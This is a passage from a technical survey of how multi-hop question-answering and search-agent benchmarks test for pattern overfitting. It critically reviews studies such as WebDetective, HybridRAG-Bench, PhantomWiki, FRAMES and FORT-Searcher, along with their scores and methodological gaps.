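| Specification hint | Which former footballer on radio station 5AA is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Find the person who fits every clue |
| No hint | Who is his father? | Work out which facts to look for and how they lead to the answer |

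All three questions have the same answer, Graham Cornes. In the version without hints, the intended route starts at Kane's page, which names his brother Chad. Chad's page leads to his stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's page names her husband Graham. The agent then has to infer that Graham is Kane's father.

On the ordinary web, an agent wouldn't need this route, because a single page could name Kane's father. Song and colleagues therefore made a controlled copy of Wikipedia that hides each entity in the chain until the agent opens the page before it. The agent can't find Nicole by searching for her directly or come across Graham's name on an unrelated page. It can still take a different valid route or fill a gap from memory, and the scoring allows for both.

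To build the benchmark, they started with single-step questions about Wikipedia pages and removed the direct link between the subject and the answer. Software then searched for the shortest remaining path of links between them. Most such paths have nothing to do with the question, such as a chain of universities between two relatives, so they kept a question only if it passed three checks with the language model Qwen3-235B:

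- The model couldn't answer the question without evidence.
- It could answer with the sentences from every step.
- It could no longer answer if any one of those sentences was missing.

Two researchers then reviewed about 450 of the remaining questions by hand and kept 200, rejecting those with gaps in the reasoning or wording that still revealed a step. The third check resembles the tests for disconnected reasoning and makes WebDetective a stricter multi-hop benchmark than most. As with SeedRG's filter, though, other models may still know some of the answers.

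### What the WebDetective scores show

The preprint *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) reports results for 25 models, each allowed up to 40 tool calls per question. OpenAI's o3-Pro did best, answering 56% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each scored 50.5%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 44.5%. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. Much stronger models have come out since the preprint.

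Song and colleagues conclude that systems are good at following a reasoning path that the question supplies but fail when they have to discover one. If that is right, high scores on HotpotQA and BrowseComp partly reflect skill at following hints. This claim about pattern overfitting is plausible, because a system trained on path hints could learn to turn each phrase of a question into a search, which doesn't work when the question asks only for someone's father and gives no hints about how to find him.

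But the preprint's more detailed results don't fit this explanation very well. GPT-5 had all the facts it needed, whether from the pages it opened or from memory, for 79% of the questions, yet it answered only 50.5% correctly. In many cases it had apparently found enough of the path and still got the answer wrong. The preprint identifies combining the evidence as a more serious bottleneck than finding it.

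Some of these failures disappeared when a model received only the relevant evidence, without its earlier searches and irrelevant pages. This suggests that models have trouble with long, cluttered contexts, which could also affect questions with hints. Song and colleagues could reply that discovering a path includes recognizing that the facts belong together, which an agent can fail to do even after opening the right pages. The results don't show which description is better.

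Memory also complicates the scores. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had all the necessary facts for only 16% of the questions by this measure but answered 24% correctly. It must have recalled or guessed some answers, or reached them by a route the measure missed.

The larger problem is that questions without hints are harder for any solver, including a person. Suppose each page links to 30 others. If a question names the relation to follow at each of three steps, the solver has to find three particular links, but without those hints there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 possible paths. A sensible agent wouldn't search these at random, since it would try family members first when looking for someone's father, but it would still have more to do than an agent that was given the steps.

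The hint-free version also requires more inference. With the path hint, the system can stop when it finds Nicole's husband. Without it, the system must also infer that her husband is Chad's father and that Chad and Kane have the same father. A stepmother can remarry and half-brothers can have different fathers, so a careful system might reasonably hesitate.

A score of 56% therefore isn't evidence of overfitting by itself. Song and colleagues didn't run the same questions with hints in the same restricted copy of Wikipedia, so the scores don't show how much hints would have helped. They also report no human score. Comparing WebDetective with HotpotQA can't isolate the effect of hints either, because the two benchmarks differ in their facts, documents and the routes open to the agent.

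An evaluator could write all three forms of each question and run them with the same documents and search limit. A fourth condition, in which the model receives all the evidence at once, would show how well it combines facts without having to search for them. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) includes such a condition and another in which agents get only the question and basic instructions for the search tool. It also measures the share of necessary facts that an agent's searches find.

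To connect the results to training, the evaluator would need at least two otherwise similar systems, one trained on questions with path hints and the other on questions with specification hints. If each system does better than the other on the kind of question it was trained on, general difficulty can't explain the result, because both face the same questions. If both do worse without hints, those questions may be harder.

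## Generating a new test set from recent documents or an invented world

Editing existing questions limits an evaluator to the structures that the benchmark's documents support. A generator, a program that writes new questions and their answers, offers a wider choice of structures. It needs facts that models haven't memorized, which can come from documents published after the models' training data ends or from a world that software makes up.

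Recent documents resemble what real users search, but they stop being new once developers train on them. Software can replace an invented world in seconds and work out every correct answer, but the articles describing it are much simpler than real text. Neither source guarantees new reasoning patterns, because generators repeat patterns of their own.

### Questions from recent documents

In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen models questions from CRAG, a RAG benchmark whose movie and sports questions date from March 2024. They provided no documents, to show how quickly models become able to answer a test's questions from memory.

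| Model | Training data ends | Movies | Sports | Movies, fast-changing facts | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24% | 16% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 44% | 33% | 22% | 27% |

Accuracy without retrieval roughly doubled from the first model to the last. When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021) and Qwen3 answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024).

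Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain the rise, because the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote between pairs of answers, went up by only 6.7%. But that percentage isn't meaningful, because these ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players' ratings matters. The 84-point difference implies that voters would prefer Qwen3's answer to Qwen2's about 62% of the time, so some of the rise could come from a better model. The results for fast-changing facts are more convincing, since accuracy rose at least fourfold.

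Their own benchmark, HybridRAG-Bench, uses papers that are newer than the tested models' training data. A five-step procedure generates it:

1. Software collects papers from the repository arXiv by subject, keyword and date.
2. A program called EvoKG uses a language model to extract entities and relations, merges different names for the same thing, and links each fact to its supporting text. The result is a knowledge graph.
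3. The software samples a path through the graph. The last entity on the path is the answer.
4. A language model receives the path, the supporting text and a few example questions, and writes a question with its answer. It has instructions to decline if the evidence is insufficient.
5. A language model discards questions that the evidence doesn't answer, and filters remove unclear questions and those with phrases such as "in this paper".

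The test set has six types of question. Two are ordinary single-hop and multi-hop questions. A third type adds a condition, such as a year, to a single-hop question, and a fourth consists of difficult multi-hop questions that pass through entities with many links, which gives the system more wrong links it could follow. Counterfactual questions change one fact and ask what would follow, and open-ended questions ask for an explanation. The finished set has 2,869 questions about reinforcement learning, technology policy and bioinformatics, and only about a third of the questions are multi-hop.

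On the reinforcement learning questions, the language model DeepSeek V3.2 answered 38% correctly without retrieval and 44% with plain RAG. Think-on-Graph 2.0 and EvoReasoner, which search the knowledge graph as well as the text, scored 64% and 76%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the benchmark distinguishes good retrieval and reasoning from bad.

That may be true, but the comparison favors the graph methods. The questions come from paths in EvoKG's graph, and these methods search the same graph, so they can follow the path that produced each question, while plain RAG has only the text. Four of the seven researchers behind HybridRAG-Bench also developed both EvoKG and EvoReasoner, so the winning method may suit this kind of graph particularly well. Some of the other methods may also have been set up badly. With HippoRAG 2, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 18% of the single-hop reinforcement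 learning questions, fewer than without retrieval, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 43%.

Qwen2.5-72B answered 83% to 92% of the counterfactual questions correctly without documents when it reasoned step by step, but only 23% to 49% with plain RAG. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that these questions test reasoning more than retrieval. The generator also had to write cautious answers with no unsupported facts, so a sensible but generic reply may often match them.

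The counterfactual questions make up 18% of the policy questions but 42% of those that Qwen2.5-72B got right without retrieval. If we recalculate the scores from the results for each type, plain RAG beats step-by-step reasoning without documents by only 5 points on the whole policy set (44% to 39%), but by 21 points without the counterfactual questions (48% to 27%). Publication dates alone therefore don't ensure that a question needs retrieval, so evaluators should test each type without documents, as with the CRUMQs that Liu, Li and colleagues built partly from recent articles.

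In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar procedure to company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing grants. They used GPT-4.1 to extract facts, merged the facts into graphs, and searched the graphs for four shapes, which they describe as templates for the questions.

| Shape | Links between entities | Questions in the test portion |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | A → B | 3,000 |
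| Chain | A → B → C, sometimes one link longer | 2,266 |
| Star | A → B and A → C | 617 |
| Inverted star | A → C and B → C | 144 |

They removed groups of facts that all appeared in a single passage, so a multi-hop question should need at least two passages. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then rated how reasonable, clear and correct each question was, and they kept only the questions that scored more than 3 out of 5 on all three.

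Chains make up three quarters of the multi-hop test questions. The finance set has only 24 inverted stars, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points either way, too wide to show whether a system handles that shape worse than others. The documents explain only part of the imbalance, because the policy graph contained 7,377 suitable inverted stars, but only 313 became questions in the training and test portions combined.

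RARE's training and test portions contain the same four shapes, so the benchmark has no held-out structures.

### Questions from an invented world

*SynthWorlds* kept the structure of real facts and changed the names. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, instead generate a whole population and its relationships from scratch:

1. Software generates family trees and makes pairs of people friends at random.
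2. It gives each person a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies.
3. It writes a short article about each person from fixed sentences, such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
4. A grammar produces question templates, and the software fills in the blanks.
5. A program in Prolog, a programming language for logic, works out the answers.

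Gong and colleagues also tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors. The fixed sentences are dull but reliable.

The grammar is a short list of replacement rules. One rule starts a question with "Who is R?", and another replaces R with "the [relation] of" followed by either a name or another R. Using the second rule once gives "Who is the friend of David?", and using it three times can give "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" Other rules ask for a job or hobby, count relatives, or identify the last person in the question by an attribute instead of a name.

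A Prolog program contains the same facts as the articles, along with definitions of family relations. For example, it defines a person's nephew as a son of that person's sibling. The articles list only immediate family, so finding a nephew takes two steps and a second cousin takes five. The program returns everyone who fits, so the answer key is complete even when a question has several correct answers.

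A model has almost certainly never seen a particular invented world. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, which allows 2<sup>1225</sup> different friendship networks, and varying their jobs and hobbies adds more possible worlds.

An evaluator can change two settings. The number of people determines how many articles there are, and the depth of the grammar determines how long the questions can get. Gong and colleagues tested worlds of 50 to 10,000 people, with 500 questions for each. These are the F1 scores of Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over three worlds of each size:

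| How the model got its information | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles, immediate answer | 25.6 | 11.6 | too long |
| All articles, step-by-step reasoning | 48.4 | 26.0 | too long |
| Four retrieved articles, immediate answer | 17.6 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Search agent | 35.8 | 35.6 | 30.9 |

The search agent did worse than step-by-step reasoning in the smallest world, but its score fell only 5 points as the collection grew a hundredfold. All the methods did worse on questions with more steps. Methods with a single round of retrieval scored close to zero once questions had about five steps, while models given every article didn't fall that low until about 15 steps. Single-round retrieval supplied only four articles, so a long chain could easily include people whose articles the model never saw. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones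 would probably score higher.

The two settings don't separate retrieval from reasoning completely. With about 600 hobbies, at most one or two people share a given hobby in a world of 50, but about eight do in a world of 5,000. The question "Who is the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" therefore has many more starting points and answers in the larger world. About half of the templates begin this way, so many questions also take longer to work through as the world grows. An evaluator can avoid this by using only questions with a single answer.

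The gap between immediate answers and step-by-step reasoning is also hard to interpret, because the step-by-step prompt included worked examples of the same kinds of question from another invented world. Some of the improvement could come from seeing the patterns in advance. To test unfamiliar patterns, an evaluator should remove such examples or limit them to familiar patterns.

### How the generator brings patterns back

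All 50 of PhantomWiki's templates describe a chain. Each starts from a named person or an attribute, follows zero or more relations, and ends with a person, an attribute or a count. Greater depth adds longer chains but no comparisons between two people. The paths in HybridRAG-Bench are also chains, as are all the news questions that Lee and colleagues generated.

A search agent trained on chains from MuSiQue or 2WikiMultihopQA would already have seen the structure that all three share, and generating another thousand worlds with the same grammar wouldn't change that.

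A known grammar makes it easier to hold out question patterns. Gong and colleagues note that theirs could include comparisons and questions with several constraints. An evaluator could then ask "What is the hobby of the brother of David?" and "Which friend of David has the same hobby as his brother?" about the same articles. The first is a chain, while the second requires matching the results of two separate searches. Prolog can answer both, so the answer key is just as reliable for the new pattern.

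When a language model writes the questions, it also adds repetition of its own. In *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) studied the questions a model writes when given the same prompt with different documents. For a set of coronavirus papers, the model tended to write long, detailed questions, often with two parts. Experts had written much shorter questions about the same papers, such as "What is RANBP2?"

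Of the model's 2,000 questions about these papers, 92% shared a four-word sequence with another question. To measure how much sentence structures repeated, Filice and colleagues also replaced each word with its part of speech and compressed the resulting file. More repetition makes such a file shrink more, and this one shrank by a factor of 7.9.

Their tool, DataMorgana, reduces this repetition by choosing each question's characteristics at random from several lists. One list covers how the user phrases things, for example, and another covers whether the user is an expert. The default lists allow 64 combinations. On the coronavirus papers, the share of questions with a repeated four-word sequence fell to 37%, and the compression factor fell to 5.6.

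DataMorgana's questions were more varied, but a language model classified only 89% of them as answerable from their source document, compared with 98% of those from the fixed prompt. The lists control wording and answer type more than reasoning structure. DataMorgana generates each question from one document, so a set that looks diverse on these measures could still contain no multi-hop questions.

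### How finely to vary the questions

An evaluator has to decide how many kinds of question to generate. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* presents HieraRAG, a procedure for deciding this. It divides questions by complexity, answer type and wording into two, four or eight categories. A division is useful if a RAG system does noticeably better on some categories than on others, so HieraRAG measures the standard deviation of the categories' average scores. Each score is the cosine similarity between the system's answer and the reference answer, which is close to 1 when the two mean nearly the same thing.

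| What varies | 2 categories | 4 categories | 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Answer type | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Wording | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

The paper concludes that complexity benefits from eight categories, whereas four are enough for answer type and wording. Chance could account for some of this, because the averages of smaller categories vary more even if the categories are equally hard. For example, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of eight groups of 56 questions will have a standard deviation of about 0.027 by chance. The spread of 0.053 for complexity probably reflects a real difference, but the drop from 0.044 to 0.037 for answer type may well be due to chance.

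The scoring also produces odd results. Answers to questions that ask for an exact phrase from the text scored 0.62, while answers to questions that compare concepts scored 0.77. It seems unlikely that the system was worse at copying phrases than at comparing concepts. A one-word reference answer may have low similarity to a correct response written as a full sentence.

A separate experiment with 1,000 questions gives a clearer reason to control the wording. The BM25 retriever's average precision was 0.56 when questions used vocabulary similar to the document's and 0.20 when they used different vocabulary. BM25 matches words, so the gap would probably be smaller for other retrievers. But if a question generator reuses the documents' words for one reasoning pattern and not for another, the difference in retrieval could be mistaken for a difference in reasoning.

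The categories may not be reliable. Two annotators accepted 98% of the reference answers in a sample of 110 questions, but on the 60 questions they also sorted into the fine categories, agreement was only 29%, even counting matches on the broader category. Telling a language model to write a particular kind of question evidently doesn't ensure that readers will recognize it as that kind.

### Why FRAMES uses human-written questions

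Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) first tried to generate FRAMES, the benchmark in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, with a language model. They gave it several Wikipedia articles and told it to write questions that needed all of them. More than 30% of the questions and answers contained made-up information, and the model had trouble writing questions that required more than four articles. After manual removal of the faulty questions, the same model could answer only about 32% of the rest, so the instruction did produce hard questions.

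They therefore gave the core of the instruction to human annotators, who wrote 824 questions that each need between 2 and 15 articles to answer. Roughly 13% need five or more. Three months later, annotators rechecked the answers and removed the 5.5% of questions whose answers were no longer true. They also added dates to questions whose answers might change, and dropped yes-or-no questions because a system could get about half of them right by guessing.

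Newer models probably make fewer errors than the one Krishna and colleagues used in 2024. But their experience suggests that a generator may make more mistakes on complicated structures, which could distort a test of pattern overfitting. If 5% of the questions with familiar patterns and 25% of those with new patterns are faulty, a system that correctly answers 80% of the valid questions of each kind would score 76% on the familiar patterns and 60% on the new ones.

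Questions written by people can still be answerable from memory or similar in structure. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 41% of the FRAMES questions without retrieval, because the facts come from Wikipedia. The annotators all worked from the same instruction, which may have led them to write questions with similar structures. About 36% of the questions combine several constraints that point to one answer, much like those in BrowseComp.

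### Checks before using a generated test

To check that the questions are answerable, the evaluator should give people and a strong model the gold context and see whether they reach the reference answer. Filice and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to write the questions and to judge them, so it may have made the same mistakes in both roles. A model from another developer is a better judge.

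**A unique answer.** Prolog can list all the correct answers in an invented world, but finding them all in real documents is much harder. The filters in HybridRAG-Bench check only the sampled path and its supporting text, so they can't detect a second correct answer in another paper. Searching the whole graph would help only partly, because EvoKG recovered 71% of the facts in a separate test. The evaluator can have several systems search the full collection, then inspect any answer that differs from the reference but has a supporting document.

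**Pattern diversity.** The evaluator should count templates and reasoning structures in the finished questions, as in an audit of an existing benchmark. The generator's settings are not a reliable substitute, since the filters may remove some structures more often than others. Each held-out pattern also needs enough questions for a useful comparison. RARE's 24 inverted-star questions in finance are too few.

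If human reviewers find 10 faulty questions in a random sample of 100, the true share in the full test set is probably between 5% and 18%. That error rate may be acceptable for a single overall score, but not for comparing reasoning patterns if the faults are concentrated in one pattern. Reviewers should therefore check a separate sample for each pattern, without knowing which patterns the system trained on.

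Ideally, another team should build a second generator with a different language model, fact extractor and set of templates. If both generators produced only chains, they would share the most important limitation. For HybridRAG-Bench, a simple version would be to rebuild the graph with another extractor, KGGen, which recovered 66% of the facts in a test that was also run on EvoKG. If EvoReasoner kept its lead on questions from the new graph, its score would be less likely to come from a special fit with EvoKG. To test for pattern overfitting, the evaluator would similarly check whether the gap between familiar and held-out patterns appears with both generators.

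## Testing whether training or tuning on some patterns carries over to others

If an evaluator can train the model, the most direct test for pattern overfitting is to train it on some patterns, hold others out, and test it on both before and after training. This table uses invented scores to show how to read the results.

| Model | Chain questions | Comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% |
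| Trained on chains | 65% | 35% |
| Trained on comparisons | 45% | 58% |

The model trained on chains scores 30 points higher on chains than on comparisons, but 10 points of that gap existed before training. Training added 25 points on chains and 5 on comparisons. The last row shows that scores on comparisons could have risen by 28 points, so less than a fifth of the possible improvement carried over. Without that row, the small gain on comparisons could just mean that they are hard to improve.

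The test questions should again use facts that the model hasn't memorized. Training also teaches things unrelated to reasoning, such as the expected answer format. These raise scores on both the trained patterns and the others, which makes the transfer look greater than it is.

Few published experiments hold out patterns in this way. Most hold out whole datasets, so readers have to work out how much of the test relied on patterns that were absent from the training or tuning data.

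### Reinforcement learning on fictional questions

Kabra and colleagues trained models on questions that software generated from templates, then tested them on ordinary benchmarks. They used four small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and four kinds of training question:

- chains of relations between invented people, from PhantomWiki
- arithmetic word problems, from a generator called GSM-∞
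- puzzles that ask how two members of a family are related
- puzzles that ask which speakers are lying

Each training set had 10,000 questions, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The tests used 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, CofCA and SynthWorlds.

All four kinds of training improved results on the five benchmarks. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained the most. Training on PhantomWiki raised its F1 scores by 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark. These are relative gains from low starting scores, such as 36 on HotpotQA and 14 on MuSiQue, but even a 56% rise would take a score from 36 to 56.

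The arithmetic results are the best evidence here against pattern overfitting. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems raised Qwen3-0.6B's HotpotQA score from 36 to 48, even though those problems share neither wording nor facts with HotpotQA. Training on PhantomWiki is a weaker test because its chains resemble many benchmark questions, so a model could benefit from the shared structure.

Some of the improvement could have come from learning the answer format. To check, Kabra and colleagues trained the models by rewarding them only for putting the answer between the right markers. This raised the HotpotQA score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 2 to 43, so an evaluator without this control could have mistaken better formatting for better reasoning. The other three models gained little or did worse.

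Kabra and colleagues go too far in concluding that those three models' gains from the synthetic questions must come entirely from learning to combine facts. The control rules out only the answer markers as another explanation. The models might also have learned to give shorter answers or to finish within the length limit. Training on the puzzles about liars helped too, even though those puzzles contain no documents to combine.

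There is better evidence that the reasoning itself improved. MuSiQue and CofCA include the answers to the intermediate steps of their questions, and the models' written reasoning contained those answers more often as training went on. Better guessing of the final answer would not explain this increase.

Training also helped with problems longer than those in the training set. The PhantomWiki training questions required up to nine documents, and the arithmetic problems up to 20 operations. On new invented worlds, the two Qwen3 models improved at every length, including lengths beyond those limits, so they evidently hadn't memorized a routine with a fixed number of steps. But the longer problems were still chains, so the result doesn't show that training on chains helps with comparisons.

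### Where the transfer was weaker

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions gave a very different result. Kabra and colleagues tried it with the arithmetic problems and two of the models.

| Model and training | Accuracy on new arithmetic problems | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 2.4% | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on solutions | 77.4% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 47.9 |
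| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 13.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on solutions | 77.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 66.6 |

Fine-tuning the smaller model on solutions raised its arithmetic score by 75 points but its HotpotQA score by only 4, a gain that could be chance with 500 questions. The larger model's HotpotQA score fell slightly. Pattern overfitting would look like this, with a large gain on the training task and almost none elsewhere.

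It could also be specific to these solutions, which assign a letter to each quantity and then calculate with the letters. Learning to write this way would do little to help a model answer a question about a band's singer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning in general, and some search agents trained only by imitation improve on datasets they haven't seen.

When Kabra and colleagues trained models on 10,000 real questions instead of synthetic ones, the largest gains on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue each came from that benchmark's own training set. They attribute the advantage of real questions over synthetic ones to richer language, but that doesn't fully explain why each real dataset helped most with its own test. Recurring patterns are a plausible reason, but so are the benchmark's topics and its way of phrasing answers, which affects the F1 score.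 Comparing results on familiar and unfamiliar patterns within each benchmark would help separate these explanations.

Results were also less consistent for two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Kabra and colleagues lacked the memory to train them with the same settings and ran each only once, so the inconsistency could be due to the models' size or the poorer training. We can't assume that the gains extend to much larger models.

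None of these experiments involved retrieval, because the prompt contained all the evidence. For a PhantomWiki question, that meant the articles about all 25 people in its world. The results suggest that a model can learn to combine facts on one kind of problem and use this skill on another. They don't show whether search habits carry over, and a search agent could still have learned to look things up in only one order.

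### Search agents tested on other datasets

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer in *From Evidence to Trajectory* with an agent called EviPath. Its planner splits the question into smaller ones, and its executor retrieves documents to answer each one. To make training examples, they gave a larger model the question, the correct answer and the gold context, and had it work out a series of searches that would lead to that answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate these examples. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

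| Training data | Tested on MuSiQue | Tested on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 19.5 |
| Only the other of these two datasets | 35.9 | 38.8 |
| HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.3 | 53.8 |

Training on HotpotQA alone produced 78% of the full gain on MuSiQue, and training on MuSiQue alone produced 56% of the full gain on HotpotQA. Much of what the agent learned was therefore useful on both benchmarks. This probably included how to work as a planner and executor, which the untrained model had never practised.

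The remaining difference doesn't measure overfitting alone, because the full model also trained on far more examples. MuSiQue supplied about 18,000 examples and HotpotQA about 86,000, which may partly explain why MuSiQue was less useful.

A difference in reasoning structure may be another reason. HotpotQA and MuSiQue both contain many two-hop chains, and 72% of MuSiQue's training questions have two hops. But MuSiQue has no comparison questions, which make up 19% of the questions in HotpotQA. If the agent trained on MuSiQue failed most of these, that could explain much of its 15-point shortfall. Li and colleagues don't report the transfer scores by question type, so we can't tell whether it did. Breaking the scores down this way would be easy, and would test for pattern overfitting much better than the overall score does.

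An agent would learn such patterns in its planner. Replacing the trained planner with an untrained one lowered the average score on the three datasets from 63.1 to 38.1, while replacing the executor lowered it only to 55.4. Li and colleagues wrote different example solutions for different question types, and the resulting training data mostly uses parallel searches for comparison questions and successive searches for chain questions. These plans are sensible, but they don't show how the planner handles a question that fits neither type.

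A third transfer test, from 2WikiMultihopQA to QALD-10, a set of knowledge-graph questions, is harder to interpret. The agent answered 43.9% of the questions exactly right, but without the untrained model's score we don't know how much training helped.

### How different the "out-of-domain" datasets are

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRAG-R1*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The agent can search, plan, summarize its notes and delete steps that turn out to be wrong. They tested it on these two datasets and on five others they call out-of-domain.

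The most useful comparison in the results is with ReAct, which prompts a model, without further training, to alternate between reasoning and searching. The table gives F1 scores for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Test set | In the training data? | ReAct | AgenticRAG-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yes | 34.4 | 44.0 | 9.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Yes | 25.1 | 32.9 | 7.8 |
| Bamboogle | No | 24.9 | 31.5 | 6.6 |
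| FRAMES | No | 10.5 | 16.2 | 5.7 |
| MuSiQue | No | 13.9 | 16.5 | 2.6 |
| TriviaQA | No | 46.0 | 56.6 | 10.6 |
| Natural Questions | No | 27.2 | 37.2 | 10.0 |

The average advantage was 8.7 points on the two training datasets and 7.1 on the other five. Among those five, the largest gains were on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where most questions need only one fact. The remaining three are multi-hop, like the training datasets, and the average advantage on them was 5.0 points. This smaller advantage is consistent with some overfitting to the training datasets' patterns, though these three datasets may also be harder to improve on.

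ReAct isn't the untrained version of the same agent, so the differences partly reflect the effect of the extra actions. Some scores are also erratic. When Jiang and colleagues raised the step limit from 15 to 20 and then to 30, the agent's Bamboogle score went from 32 to 14 and then to 35, so a difference of a few points on that dataset doesn't mean much.

Calling these datasets "out-of-domain" also overstates how different they are. The agent searches the same copy of Wikipedia for all of them, and nearly all the questions ask for a short factual answer. FRAMES is probably the most different, because many of its questions combine several constraints. The agent improved on FRAMES, but only to a score of 16.

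In a similar test with less even results, *GTA-RAG* (2026) trains an agent on 2,000 synthetic questions, 95% of them two-hop, and then on 10,000 from HotpotQA. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent beat Search-R1 by 7 to 15 points on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, but scored 3 to 6 points lower on two sets of mostly single-fact questions. Training may have specialized the agent for multi-hop questions, but the two agents also use different retrievers, which could explain the lower scores instead.

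*GTA-RAG* also reports the share of 1,000 held-out synthetic questions for which its agent finds all the necessary documents. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 54% to 74% when the reward included finding the right documents as well as answering correctly. This is good evidence that the reward improves searching, but the same procedure generated the training and test questions, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other patterns.

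Evaluators should report the gain from training separately for each reasoning structure, not just for each dataset. For an agent trained on HotpotQA, MuSiQue's four-hop branching questions are a better test of transfer than its two-hop chains.

### When training questions don't require the intended search

When an agent trains on a question, it may also practise something other than the question's intended structure. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in questions like those in BrowseComp, where many clues point to one hidden answer.

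They start from the set of clues in a question. Some subsets of the clues are enough to identify the answer, and an agent needs to check only one such subset, *P*. Suppose the agent has no relevant prior knowledge and never guesses. The smallest number of searches it needs, *Q*\*, then has a lower limit:

*Q*\* ≥ min<sub>*P*</sub> max{*M*(*P*), *d*(*P*)}

*M*(*P*) is the smallest number of searches that can confirm every clue in *P*. *d*(*P*) is the number of searches the agent must do in sequence because each requires a name or fact from the one before. The agent can choose whichever subset of clues needs the fewest searches. If a question has ten clues but one search finds a page confirming two that together identify the answer, *Q*\* is 1, however complicated the full graph is.

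Deng and colleagues describe four ways in which a complicated question can become easy:

- **One page covers several clues.** A question gave a long description of a company in the Pacific. The first search returned a snippet that named Grey Investment Group and matched several of the clues.
- **One clue is too specific.** A question gave four clues to a year, but a search for a television network's first regular colour programmes was enough to suggest 1951.
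- **The question contains a searchable phrase.** One asked for a union leader and included part of a public statement. Searching for those words led directly to Jack Munro.
- **The model already knows the answer.** A question described a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and a legendary queen. The model proposed Cleopatra before it had searched for anything.

The first three are shortcuts, and the last is knowledge leakage. To detect them, Deng and colleagues measure the "answer hit time", the first round in which the correct answer appears in either the search results or the model's own text. They also count searches and record whether the model outputs the answer before a search returns it.

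OpenSeeker, an open set of training questions, shows why the number of searches can be misleading. A strong model averaged 50.2 searches on the questions it solved, but the answer had appeared by round 2.5 on average. In 20% of these cases, the model named the answer before any search had returned it. An agent that imitates such examples mostly sees steps taken after the answer has appeared.

One round can include several searches, so 2.5 rounds isn't the same as 2.5 searches. The answer may also appear in a list of names long before the model has any basis for choosing it. The figures also depend on the model. A weaker one used 84.7 searches on OpenSeeker, and the answer first appeared at round 9.3. On Deng and colleagues' own questions, it used 141 searches and the answer first appeared at round 46.9, so their questions do seem to delay the answer's appearance much longer.

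Hit time is useful for tests as well as training data. If familiar and held-out questions both have four hops, but the answer appears at round 3 in one group and round 12 in the other, the groups aren't equally difficult in practice.

### Whether FORT-Searcher learned a general skill

To make questions with fewer shortcuts, Deng and colleagues choose obscure subjects, take facts from different sources, and replace exact details with vague ones. For example, "1863" can become "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong agent then attempts each question, and the procedure revises any that the agent solves too quickly. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen model on 40,000 successful searches by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

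| Benchmark | 4B model, before and after | 9B model, before and after | 35B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 53.2 → 74.4 | 57.4 → 75.2 | 62.9 → 83.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 40.3 → 74.6 | 55.4 → 75.6 | 63.2 → 83.6 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 78.0 → 81.0 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 82.7 → 87.0 |
| WideSearch | 53.3 → 57.9 | 58.4 → 63.5 | 62.3 → 74.1 |

Every score rose, including on WideSearch, which requires many answers in a table instead of one hidden entity. This suggests the agents learned something general, perhaps to keep searching and to check what they find.

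But the gains were much larger on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which have the same form as the training questions. The xbench scores had less room to rise, but the difference remains when gains are measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. Training closed 42% to 57% of that distance on the two BrowseComp sets and 10% to 31% on the other two benchmarks.

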